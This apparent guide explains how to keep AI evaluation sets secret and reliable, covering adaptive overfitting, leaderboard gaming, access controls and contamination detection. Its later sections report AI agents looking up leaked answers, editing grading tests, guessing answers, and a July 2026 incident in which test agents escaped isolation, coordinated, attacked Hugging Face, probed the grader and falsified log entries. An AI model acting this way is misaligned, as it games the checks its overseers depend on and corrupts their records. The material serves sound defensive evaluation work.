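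Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on simulated data with 10,000 features unrelated to the labels, so no program's true accuracy could exceed 50%. The training set and the hidden set each had 10,000 examples. A simulated analyst kept features whose chance correlations with the labels agreed in both sets. A classifier combining 500 of these features scored over 63% on both sets. Each feature correlated slightly with the hidden labels by chance, and combining the features added up these small effects. When the analyst could access the hidden set only through Thresholdout, the overfitting disappeared. In a second simulation, 20 features carried real information, and the analyst could still use them to build a good classifier.

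A set of 500 cases is too small for the method's formal guarantee. The proof requires about 25 million gate cases for 40 revisions, a budget of five, and answers accurate to within five points with 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues say the proof's settings are not meant for direct use, and they used less noise in their own experiment than the proof requires. A small company could use the same idea without the guarantee by telling the team only whether the development and gate scores roughly agree.

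### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, set out to protect the leaderboards of prediction competitions. Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, scored submissions on one part of the test data during the competition and used another part for the final ranking. It limited how often people could submit, but published scores to five decimal places.

The Ladder publishes a new score only if it beats the best published score by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. If the support company sets the margin at ten cases and the best published count is 400, a revision that passes 406 cases still gets a published count of 400. A revision that passes 411 beats 400 by more than ten, so the program rounds its count to the nearest ten and publishes 410. If the next revision passes 418, only eight more than 410, the program repeats 410. Since every new record adds at least ten, the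 program can publish at most ten more records after the first 400, however many revisions the team tries.

To test the Ladder, Blum and Hardt simulated an attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 random yes-or-no labels. The attacker submits many lists of random guesses, keeps those that get more than half right, and combines them by majority vote. Each kept list matches slightly more than half of the leaderboard's labels, so the combined list matches noticeably more, although it does no better than chance on other data. Kaggle's method reported a large false gain, which in theory grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Under the Ladder, the false gain was no larger than the best of that many random lists would show by luck. Each new best score makes the next one harder to reach, so the attacker gets little useful feedback.

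Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of cases. This bound barely increases with more submissions, but it is small only when n is large. With 500 cases, 40 submissions and steps of ten cases, the bound is still more than 60 points.

A second version of the Ladder sets its margin automatically, publishing a score if the gain exceeds one standard error of the difference between the new revision and the old best. A revision that changes 20 results has to gain five cases, while one that changes 160 has to gain 13. This rule is lenient for a release gate, since about 15% of revisions with no real improvement would pass on their first try. When Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, the rankings hardly changed. Little overfitting had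 occurred in that contest, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder does not distort an accurate leaderboard.

Bertran and colleagues used an even more restrictive version, which answers only yes or no to whether the new model beats the best so far. It stops after a fixed number of questions or a fixed number of yeses, whichever comes first. Capping the yeses limits what the team can learn, because a long run of noes reveals little and the positions of the yeses determine the full set of answers. With 500 cases, at most 40 questions and at most five yeses, their formula guarantees with 95% confidence that the first record score is within 7.3 points of the model's true rate and the fifth is within 12.9. Gallego's limit for 40 unrestricted yes-or-no answers was 18 points.

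### Setting a feedback budget

Most companies can apply these ideas by setting a feedback budget. The support company might allow five submissions per release and answer each with "pass" or "fail". The five answers reveal at most five bits, which lowers the worst-case limit to 8.5 points. NIST's four-month rule for face-recognition software is the same kind of budget.

The company has to allow for retries when it sets the pass mark. With a mark of 415, an assistant that is still at 80% has about a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. To bring this back to about 5%, the company has to raise the mark to about 421. An assistant that has improved to 85% then has about a 70% chance of passing on each attempt, down from about 90%. A larger gate set makes this drop smaller.

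The limit on feedback applies to the whole gate set, so everyone who uses the set has to share it. If three teams each make five submissions and tell each other the results, each team has 15 results to learn from, and those from earlier releases count too. Casual remarks are also feedback. A release manager who tells a team that it passed 411 cases reveals about nine bits of information instead of the one bit in a pass/fail result.

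A team that gets only a "fail" will want to know why. Someone outside the team can read the failed cases and write new development cases about the same kind of problem. This also reveals something about the gate set, in an amount that is hard to measure in bits, but it is much safer than giving the team the failed cases. When the budget runs out, the company needs fresh cases. A later section gives the rules for retiring the old ones.

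### How much harm reuse does in practice

Older evidence from public benchmarks is mostly reassuring. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by following the original procedures with new images. According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026), accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% on ImageNet. But the models stayed in nearly the same order, and differences between the old and new images largely explained the fall. Also in 2019, Roelofs and colleagues compared public leaderboards with final results in over a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little sign of serious overfitting.

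Blum and Hardt had already suggested an explanation. If developers use the hidden set only to check whether their latest attempt scores well above their previous best, they are in effect running the Ladder by hand.

Bertran and colleagues tested this with AI agents, which can run far more experiments than a person. Agents based on Claude Opus developed models for eight tasks, including classifying images, predicting income from census data and training a small language model. In one condition, an agent received a full validation score for each model it tried, while in the other it learned only whether the model beat its previous best. On data the agents never saw, models from the second condition did as well as those from the first or slightly better on all eight tasks, with three runs per condition. The differences between approaches seem to have been large enough for the agents to choose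 between them without exact scores.

The same study measured how much information a successful strategy contains. A second agent summarised the first agent's strategy in at most 32 tokens (roughly two dozen words), and a third agent tried to reproduce the result from the summary and the training data alone. The third agent came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. This suggests that most of what the agents had learned was general advice about how to train the model, because a long list of quirks of the validation set would not have fitted into the summary.

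Agents did overfit when the researchers pushed them to. The researchers told agents to maximise the validation score no matter what, gave them the validation examples, and for several tasks made the set smaller or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. Many of the agents had trained on the validation examples, so this part of the study is better evidence about hiding the cases than about limiting the scores.

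It also produced a useful check for cheating. Fresh agents given summaries of up to 128 tokens failed to reproduce the gain at each of the 38 overfitted checkpoints, but at only 6 of the other 64. A support company could similarly ask an engineer who has never had access to the gate to rebuild a revision from a short description.

One reason for caution is that these validation sets were large, with between 5,000 and 50,000 examples for every task except language modelling. Scores vary by chance about three times as much on 500 cases as on 5,000, so small differences are much more likely to mislead the support team.

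Fregonara and colleagues measured how much choosing settings directly on the test set raises the test score. They trained 36,000 models on two image or signal tasks and three language tasks, trying 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, in each run. They then compared the test scores of the combination that did best on the test set and the one that did best on a separate validation set. The average gain from choosing on the test set ranged from 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 images in total, and from 1.3 to 2.8 points on the smallest language task, which had 2,767 examples.

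When every model had this advantage, the rankings hardly changed. The order stayed the same on three of the five tasks, and on the other two a single pair of nearly equal models swapped places. But 18 of the 40 models overtook rivals when each was the only one that had used the test set. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that comparisons between models tuned in the same way can still be meaningful.

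This is less reassuring for a release gate, which compares a score with a fixed pass mark. If choosing on the gate set adds two points to every revision's score, the order of the revisions stays the same, but an assistant that truly passes 81% of requests scores 83% and goes to customers. The study also tried only 30 combinations per run and picked them by random search, in which no choice depends on earlier results. According to the study, methods that learn from each result could inflate scores more.

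### Scores on many criteria

Most of the reassuring evidence comes from benchmarks with one main score. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) examines benchmarks that report several scores, which users weigh as they like.

Suppose a team submits three revisions. The first passes 90% of refund tests and 10% of delivery tests, the second passes 60% of each, and the third passes 10% of refund tests and 90% of delivery tests. If both subjects count equally, the overall scores are 50%, 60% and 50%, so the third revision sets no record and the Ladder would not reveal its score. But the third revision is the best so far for anyone who cares only about deliveries. With enough criteria and ways of weighting them, almost every submission can set a record under some weighting, and each record gives the team new feedback.

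Allouah and Duchi prove that this can greatly increase the number of test cases a benchmark needs. With a fixed number of criteria, the requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, k, as it does for a single score. But it grows exponentially with the number of criteria, reaching the order of √k once the number of criteria is proportional to log k. Announcing only the approximate winner under each weighting does not avoid the problem. Letting users compare models on only one criterion at a time helps more, because the requirement then reaches that level only when the number of criteria is proportional to k.

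They also attacked stored results from four public language-model benchmarks with a version of Blum and Hardt's majority-vote attack. The attacker took two real models and wrote thousands of random rules for choosing which model answered each question. The benchmark scored every rule, and the attacker combined the promising ones by majority vote. In one condition, the attacker saw a rule's scores on every task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all tasks and better on at least one. In the other, the attacker saw a rule's overall score only when it set a new record.

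The table shows results from 250 trials per benchmark. The score gap is the largest difference during the attack between the published best score and the best score on unseen questions, at the 90th percentile of trials. A false winner ranks first on the reused questions but not on the unseen ones.

| Benchmark | Score gap, task scores visible | Score gap, overall records only | False winners, task scores visible | False winners, overall records only |
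|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 10.5 points | 7.2 points | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 4.6 points | 2.0 points | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.9 points | 3.5 points | 100% | 61% |

The attacker's final combination never ranked first on the unseen questions. Revealing only overall records reduced the harm but often did not prevent it. Requiring a minimum improvement helped further. On HELM Capabilities, a half-point minimum reduced false winners to 67% when task scores were revealed and to 8% when only overall records were. Larger minimums also hide real improvements.

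These were deliberate attacks with 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others, far more than the support team's 40. Allouah and Duchi say that their results don't establish how often ordinary development runs into the problem. Still, the remedy is easy for a support company to adopt. It can set separate minimums for refunds, deliveries and stolen accounts, as the previous section recommended, but tell the team only whether a revision passed or failed overall. If it reports which of ten minimums a revision failed, it reveals up to ten bits each time.

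### Publishing only the best result

A company that tests several variants and publishes only the best score benefits from noise in the same way. Singh and colleagues, who counted Meta's 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, tried this by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical models would be rated about 22 points too high.

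Two versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference between the versions. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from testing many variants, but they report it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which made the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard.

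In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, put the gain at only about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and expected it to disappear as new votes came in. It objected that the simulated figures depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed. It also pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, and that any company could test as many private variants as the system had room for.

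Much of this dispute comes from confusing two kinds of gain. If the variants differ in quality, testing many of them helps a company find a better model, and the advantage survives new votes. LMArena considers this a benefit of the leaderboard. If the best variant was only lucky, its advantage shrinks as new votes come in, as the operators say, but it can still decide who ranks first on release day, when most people are looking. New votes also do not help if a company publishes the score of one model and releases another. When Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had customised to please voters, the operators said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer, and they promised to update their rules.

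In their reply to Singh and colleagues, the operators planned to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes, if the company had tested more than ten variants at once. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy in force since April 2026, the score of any model tested anonymously before its release stays preliminary until it has enough new votes, however many variants were tested. The policy no longer specifies the number of votes, and it still lets companies test several variants privately and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit on private variants, such as three at a time, and for every score to be published permanently.

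Counting only the votes cast after a model's release removes the lucky gain from private testing. If the model has 1,000 votes from private testing and 2,000 from after its release, averaging them all leaves about a third of that gain. The gate set also provides only new results, so a revision that the support team chose for a lucky 83.9% on the development set will score 80% on the gate set on average.

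## Who and what may see the tests

A feedback budget works only if the team has no other way to learn about the gate set. Most companies leave several other ways open, such as a shared drive, the logs of the last test run, or conversations with the colleague who wrote the cases. The tested model and the developers' AI tools may also be able to find the tests by opening files or searching the web. The company therefore has to decide what each person, supplier and program may read.

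The table gives a workable set of permissions for the support company. "Answers" are the written standards for an acceptable reply, and "grader code" includes any instructions to an AI grader.

| Who or what | Cases | Answers | Grader code | Result of each case | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test writers | yes | yes | yes | after the release decision | after the release decision |
| Evaluation operators | only to fix a fault | only to fix a fault | may run it, not change it | yes | yes |
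| Developers | no | no | no | no | pass or fail only |
| Release approvers | no | no | no | summary of serious failures | yes |
| Vendor hosting the tested model | yes, as prompts | no | no | no | no |
| Vendor hosting an AI grader | yes | yes | the grader's instructions | yes | could work it out |
| Tested model | one at a time | no | no | no | no |

Test writers don't see the results right away, because a writer who knows that the candidate failed a case may start to think the standard is too strict. Operators see the results but can't change the grader. Accountants call this separation of duties, and it is why the person who pays invoices should not also approve them. The engineer who ran the test five times and reported the best score could do so because he was both developer and tester.

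Somebody has to tell release approvers about serious failures as well as the total number of cases passed. A version that passes 420 cases but sends one customer's address to a stranger should not go out.

A test writer who joins the developing team will still remember the oddest of the 500 messages, so the move should wait until the company replaces the gate set. A small company can manage with three people outside the developing team: one who writes the cases, one who runs them and one who approves the release.

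### The evaluation service

Software should enforce these permissions, because a written rule did little to stop the agents in Prasad and colleagues' experiment. For example, when Bertran and colleagues gave agents only scores or yes-or-no answers, a separate program did the scoring, and the agents' workspace did not contain the validation examples.

The support company can build an evaluation service on the same plan:

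1. A developer submits a finished version. The service records the version's hash and checks that the team has submissions left.
2. One machine sends the 500 messages to the assistant and collects its replies, along with any changes it makes to a test copy of the company's records. This machine holds no answers.
3. The service shuts the assistant down and passes the replies to a second machine, which holds the standards and the grader.
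4. The second machine stores the result of each case where developers can't read it and compares the total with the pass mark.
5. The developer receives "pass" or "fail", plus the number of cases that broke for technical reasons.

The cases and the answers should be stored separately, and no developer's account should be able to open either. This matters more now that developers use AI coding tools, which often run with the permissions of whoever started them. The service should also count submissions itself. If an operator can grant extra attempts as a favor, the team has no real limit, so each extra attempt should require a release approver's consent and appear in the log.

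The access log records who opened which case, which version ran, what the service returned and which vendors received the prompts. Someone other than the operators should keep it, because it is partly a check on them. The log can't stop anyone from photographing a screen, but if a case leaks, it narrows the list of people who may have leaked it.

The company must remove from the gate any case that a developer or the public has seen. If 20 of the 500 cases leak, it removes them and applies the 83% pass mark to the remaining 480, so the assistant must pass 399 instead of 415. This is fair only if the leak has nothing to do with the results. Suppose the assistant passes 400 of the 500 cases and fails the gate, and an operator then emails the developers 20 of its failures. With those 20 removed, the same assistant has passed 400 of 480 and goes to customers. To keep its pass rate at 80%, the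 company would also have to remove 80 randomly chosen passes.

### What an outside provider receives

A support assistant often calls another company's model over the internet. Each call must include the customer's whole message, so a single gate run sends all 500 cases to the provider's computers. For this reason, Truong and colleagues argue that AI tests are harder to keep secret than exams. Students forget most of the questions they answer, while a provider can log every prompt word for word, and the log may end up in training data.

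The provider of the tested model does not receive the answers, but the provider of an AI grader does, because the grader has to compare each reply with them. If one provider supplies both models, it has the complete test. The company can avoid this by running the grader on its own machines or buying it from a different provider.

A no-retention contract is a provider's promise not to keep prompts after answering them. It makes accidental use in training much less likely, and it lets the customer sue if the provider breaks it. But the customer can't inspect the provider's computers, so it may never find out about a breach. The contract may also let the provider keep prompts that look like abuse. This is a particular problem for safety tests, because many of their prompts are written to look that way.

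Running a model on isolated hardware gives better assurance, because the model's developer never receives the prompts if a company uses its own machines with no outside connection. NIST's face-recognition tests work this way, but only because developers hand over their software. A company can do the same with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, but not with a model that its developer offers only over the internet.

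As a compromise, an evaluator can run a model on servers rented from a third company. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps most of the problems in its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath private. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, it tested DeepSeek's V3.2 model on servers run by Fireworks "for data security", so Fireworks received the problems but DeepSeek did not. The model scored equally well on both hosts on public benchmarks, but Fireworks returned so many errors that Epoch tested only 100 randomly chosen problems and retried each until it finished. The smaller sample gave the score a larger margin of error.

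This exposure is a minor worry for most support companies, because the provider already handles their real customers' messages and has little to gain from 500 more. The risk is greater in a public ranking or a safety test, where the provider's own reputation depends on the score.

### When the model looks for the answers

A model with tools can read anything accessible from its test environment. NIST calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task using information it would not have in the real situation. This can happen even with tests written after the model's training ended.

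The simplest way to game a test is to look up the answers online. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, tested three of Perplexity's search agents on three benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. For about 3% of the exam's questions, the agents found a copy of the test with its answers on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets. One agent replaced its own calculation with the answer it had found.

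When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. NIST cites this figure as a fall in the models' performance but doesn't mention that it covers only those questions. A total score would fall by about half a point at most, or two or three cases in a gate set of 500.

Restricting access to the original dataset is not enough to keep its answers private. Anyone with permission to download a restricted dataset can upload a public copy, and Han and colleagues found answers in copies that other users had posted. Blocking Hugging Face still leaves papers, blogs and other copies accessible. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, but the researchers suspect that some of these agents' search tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

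Agents can also find answers in the test environment or online. In SWE-bench Verified, agents fix bugs that programmers have already fixed in real software. Users of the benchmark found agents getting information about the later code from the software's git history, its record of changes. In NIST's own logs, Claude Opus 4 looked at later changes, but never at the exact fix it needed. OpenAI's o3 downloaded a newer version of the software and read the fixed code in 2 of 498 tasks. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles from past competitions, GPT-5 used an online write-up to solve a puzzle three times, and o3 did so once. Agents also found a Cybench answer accidentally left in a configuration file.

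Successful cheating appears relatively rare on most of NIST's benchmarks, but attempts are much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess at least one Cybench answer without solving the puzzle, and none succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, five models edited the tests used to grade their code. The edits failed because the scoring program restores the original tests first.

NIST now runs its coding tests offline. In its security tests, it lets agents install software and visit a short list of approved websites, because agents have legitimate reasons to read documentation. It also suggests deleting git histories and leftover files, and adding checks that the agent doesn't know about. AI reviewers search the logs for cheating, and NIST found them more reliable when they had the intended solutions. A reviewer that has the solutions should therefore be kept with the grader, where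 the tested model can't reach it.

A support company needs a simpler version of this. It can give the assistant a test copy of the knowledge base without the test writers' files, a refund tool that moves no money, and web access only if the customers' version has it.

### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability got past the controls that isolated them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers.

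Most of the agents already had an answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the benchmark's public code made the answers easy to work out. But the agents had read that the grader would check how they reached an answer, and they kept looking for a way around that check. OpenAI's own grader did not include that check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

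A model can work out hidden answers if they can be calculated from public code, and it can look for flaws to exploit in published grading code. The answers and the grader should be on machines that the model's machine can't reach, and grading should start only after the model has stopped. OpenAI had tested its isolation before the incident and the agents still got out, so the answers should stay protected even if the model's isolation fails.

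Copies held by other companies need protection too. During the incident, some agents copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Under the support company's rule, those cases would be removed from the gate set immediately.

Logs are also at risk. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 agent records it examined. The falsifications it noticed were small trials, but it could not rule out larger ones that were harder to detect. An evaluation service should therefore keep its own record of what the model sends, stored where the model can't change it.

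Unsolvable tasks seem to have contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Evaluators can reduce this risk by checking that every task has a solution and by giving the model an acceptable way to report that it is stuck. They can also monitor the test as it runs. OpenAI had not applied its monitoring of models' written reasoning to these tests, and it says that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

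### Who checks the evaluators

People who hold a secret test have a lot of power over the result, and some of them also do business with the companies they test. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) examine firms, such as Scale AI, that sell training data to companies and also rank those companies' models. Such a firm has a reason to design tests that suit its clients. Bansal and Maini argue that its rankings can be biased even if everyone acts honestly and no test question leaks.

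To show this, they used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as stand-ins for the expert staff of two such firms. Each stand-in wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one model on each set of answers. Both models then responded to 805 new requests, and each stand-in judged which response was better. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on its own answers in 50.7% of comparisons, while Claude preferred that model in only 39.1%. The experiment used AI judges and one pair of models, so it does not measure the bias of human experts. But the same bias is plausible in people, since someone who has written thousands of example answers will probably like replies that resemble them. At the support company, agents whose replies go into the training data should not also write the standards or grade the gate.

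Bansal and Maini suggest that evaluators publish their financial ties to the companies they test. They also raise the idea of separating staff who serve clients from staff who evaluate, as financial regulations require. Disclosure can work reasonably well. When xAI paid Epoch to test its Grok 4 model on FrontierMath, Epoch disclosed the payment, signed no confidentiality agreement and published a score of 2% on the hardest problems.

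Epoch handled its relationship with OpenAI less well. OpenAI had commissioned 300 of FrontierMath's problems, but did not give Epoch permission to say so until shortly before it announced its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about the arrangement. When Epoch announced the partnership, it did not say that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions. This became public in January 2025, and *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) covered the reaction. Replying to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on the forum LessWrong, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material.

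A developer who promises not to train on the problems and solutions can still use them in other ways. For example, the developer can test many versions of a model on them and keep the one that scores best, which is adaptive overfitting.

Epoch's remedy was a holdout set, a group of problems whose solutions no AI developer has. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI said it was finishing 50 such problems. OpenAI would own them and receive the questions, but not the solutions. Besiroglu had described the holdout as "unseen-by-OpenAI", which is too strong if OpenAI receives the questions. But OpenAI's models can't take the test without the questions, so withholding the solutions provides most of the protection possible. OpenAI's staff could still study the questions for the kinds of mathematics they cover, or pay someone to solve them. According to Epoch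 AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, OpenAI still had exclusive access to part of the benchmark after its June 2026 update.

### Letting outsiders check a sealed set

A company can let an outside auditor check that test cases haven't changed without showing them the whole gate set. Before testing, the company can publish a separate hash for each of the 500 cases, and the auditor can then check a random sample of cases against those hashes. The hash recorded when the set was sealed is poorly suited to this, because the auditor would need all the files to check it. Each case needs a random string added before hashing, or people could guess short messages and hash their guesses to see if they match.

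The auditor needs a fairly large sample to find mistakes. If 25 of the 500 standards are wrong, a random sample of 20 cases has about a 65% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 60 has about a 96% chance. The cases don't have to leave the gate, because the auditor can keep them confidential.

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) uses a published commitment of this general kind. The benchmark tests whether AI agents make different decisions about people depending on the race or gender their names suggest. The commitment lets a third party audit the hidden part of the benchmark without seeing it, and the leaderboard visibly distinguishes results by their level of verification.

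A hash can't show that the cases are any good or that no developer has read them. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, yet Epoch's June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of them, correcting 135 and removing 12. Only 12 problems were public, so outsiders could check very few. One of the public problems had also contained an error, and Epoch had marked several models wrong even though they correctly answered the question as written. The independent reader of a hidden set should therefore try to solve the cases as well as read them.

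Auditors also depend on the company that lets them in. METR took no payment for its investigation of the July incident, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of computing credits. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some judgement calls in drafting. Even so, the investigation produced results that would have been less credible coming from OpenAI itself. When METR pointed out gaps in its data, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them more.

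### What secrecy costs the developers

Developers who can't see failures have more trouble fixing them and may look for the wrong cause. When Epoch tested Grok 4 on the 48 private problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, connection errors affected eight of them, and Epoch's scoring generally counted such problems as wrong. Someone who saw only the total score might have blamed the model's mathematics for all eight. The support company's service therefore reports the number of technical failures.

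Bertran and colleagues' agents did well with only yes-or-no answers, but they also had plenty of training data for studying their models' mistakes. A support team needs a development set good enough for studying its assistant's mistakes. If the assistant does well on that set but keeps failing the gate, the team has little to help it find the problem except new development cases from the testers.

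Showing the team some of the failed cases creates a lot of work. Suppose the assistant passes 400 of 500 cases, and the company shows the developers 20 of the failures and replaces them with new cases. An unchanged assistant would pass about 16 of the replacements, so its expected score would rise to 416, just above the pass mark. To avoid this, the company has to pick at random which cases to reveal, so it must reveal and replace about 100 to show the developers 20 failures. If two support agents each spend 15 minutes writing the standard for every replacement, that takes 50 hours.

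This is too expensive to do after every failed attempt, but it may be worth doing once or twice a year. If the assistant fails in a dangerous way, such as giving a customer's address to a stranger, the testers should show the developers that case the same day, whatever the effect on the gate set.

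## Checking whether a model has seen the tests

Permissions can prevent new leaks but can't undo old ones, and a company doesn't control what its model provider trains on. So it also needs ways to check whether a model has already been exposed to the test cases.

A single test case can leak in many ways. Suppose a customer wrote last year, "Tracking says my parcel was delivered, but my neighbour doesn't have it and I fly on Thursday", and a test writer put the message in the gate set. An operator investigating a crash pastes it into a bug ticket, and the company later trains the assistant on its bug tickets. The evaluation log contains the message too, and somebody collecting real conversations for training mistakes the log for customer traffic. An engineer gives ten conversations from that log to a larger model and asks for 2,000 more like them. One of the new conversations describes the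 same problem with the details changed to a package, a sister next door and a train on Friday. A colleague pastes the original into the assistant's prompt as an example of a good reply, so the assistant can read the answer during the test without any training. Finally, a contractor uploads the test files to a public website, a web crawler copies them, and the model's provider trains its next model on the copy.

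A test case can be contaminated even if nobody leaks it. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private medical test based on published case reports, which standard web crawls already contain. The customer with the missing parcel may also have posted the same complaint on a public forum.

### Searching the training data

A company that trains its own assistant can search its training data directly. The simplest search splits each test case into overlapping sequences of, say, eight words and looks for each sequence in the training files and prompts. This search would have found the 75 copied tickets in the first example within minutes. Stock phrases such as "thank you for contacting us today" cause false alarms, so the search should ignore sequences that appear in thousands of conversations.

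Word matching misses reworded test items. It also misses translations, which *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) lists among the harder forms of contamination to detect. Training on such copies can greatly raise a model's scores. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Yang and colleagues in which training on rephrased test items raised a fairly small model's scores to GPT-4's level.

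To find paraphrases, the company can convert every test case and training item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning and is similar for texts with similar meanings. A program finds the training items closest to each test case, and a person or another model decides whether any of them is the same case.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all the data from the later training stages of an open model, Olmo 3, in this way. They then trained models on paraphrased test items. At realistic rates of contamination, this could raise scores on other items from the same benchmark at least as much as training on exact copies. Training on items that merely had similar embeddings gave no such gain, so without the final judgement the company would throw out useful training data about lost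 parcels.

A canary string is a random marker, such as 32 letters and digits, that test writers put in their files. Developers can delete any training document that contains it. Anyone can also give a model the first half of the string and ask for the rest. If 16 hexadecimal digits are missing, the chance of guessing them is about one in 18 billion billion, so a correct answer practically proves that the model trained on text containing the marker.

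The text containing the marker could still be a web page about the marker rather than the test itself. A greater weakness is that people copy cases without copying the marker. In the parcel example, a marker in the file header would probably reveal only one of the leaks, the public upload. Putting a marker in every case's record helps a little, because some logs and exports copy whole records.

### Testing the model from outside

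The company can't search its provider's training data, so it must look for traces of the tests in the model's behaviour. A membership test uses the probabilities that a model assigns to each word, or part of a word, in a text. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they trained on. The simplest test averages the logarithms of these probabilities. Another, called Min-K%, averages only the lowest ones, because a text the model hasn't trained on usually contains a few words with very low probabilities. A third kind compares the result with a second model's to account for text that any model can predict easily.

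These tests need word probabilities, which many providers don't supply. The signal can also be very faint because, as *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, large models usually train on each text only once, among an enormous number of others. False alarms are common too, since any model will give a high probability to "Where is my order?", even if it hasn't seen the test.

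To check whether a model has seen a test set, researchers can combine weak signals from many of its cases and compare them with signals from similar cases the model has not seen. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three such methods on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct.

One part of the study tested three methods on models whose training data was known, using 2,000 documents per dataset, roughly the size of a benchmark. The method that compares suspected documents with real unseen ones was right in 28 of 32 cases, but elsewhere it gave false alarms when the two sets differed in style or subject. The method that writes its own comparison documents was right in only 12 cases. The third, CoDeC, checks whether showing a model another example from the dataset lowers the model's confidence. It was right in 16 cases, but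 only because it labelled every dataset contaminated and half of them were.

A test can also find nothing because it is too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula for the smallest leak that a test has an 80% chance of detecting, if it gives false alarms 5% of the time:

α ≈ 2.486 / (e·√m)

Here α is the fraction of cases that leaked and m is the number of cases tested. The signal strength, e, is the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen cases, divided by the standard deviation of the unseen cases' scores. With 500 cases and a signal strength of 0.5, α is about 22%, or 111 cases. The leak of 75 cases in the first example would go undetected about half the time, even with an unlimited supply of clean cases for comparison.

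Shihab and colleagues found that this formula gave unreliable sample sizes in all nine settings where they checked it directly. Simulating the planned test in advance worked better. They also trained a small model on different versions of test items. They found that exact copies were the easiest to detect, followed by paraphrases, then copies with shuffled words.

Another check uses the order of the cases. A model that has never seen a test file should be no more likely to give the highest probability to the published order than to any other. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) compares the probability a model gives to the file in its published order with the probabilities it gives to shuffled versions. If the published order gets a higher probability than all of 999 random shuffles, the chance of this happening without contamination is one in a thousand.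 The method could detect leaks of test sets with only 1,000 examples, in models with as few as 1.4 billion parameters. The paper found little evidence of widespread contamination in four popular models.

The guarantee holds only if the published order was arbitrary. In *MEGAVERSE* (2023), the same test flagged nearly every model. One of the flagged datasets, XQuAD, groups its questions by the paragraph they refer to, which could make the published order more predictable even to a model that had never seen the dataset. A gate set saved in date order would have the same problem. The company can avoid it by shuffling the cases once before saving them. The test will still miss a leak of individual cases, or of a file that somebody has reordered.

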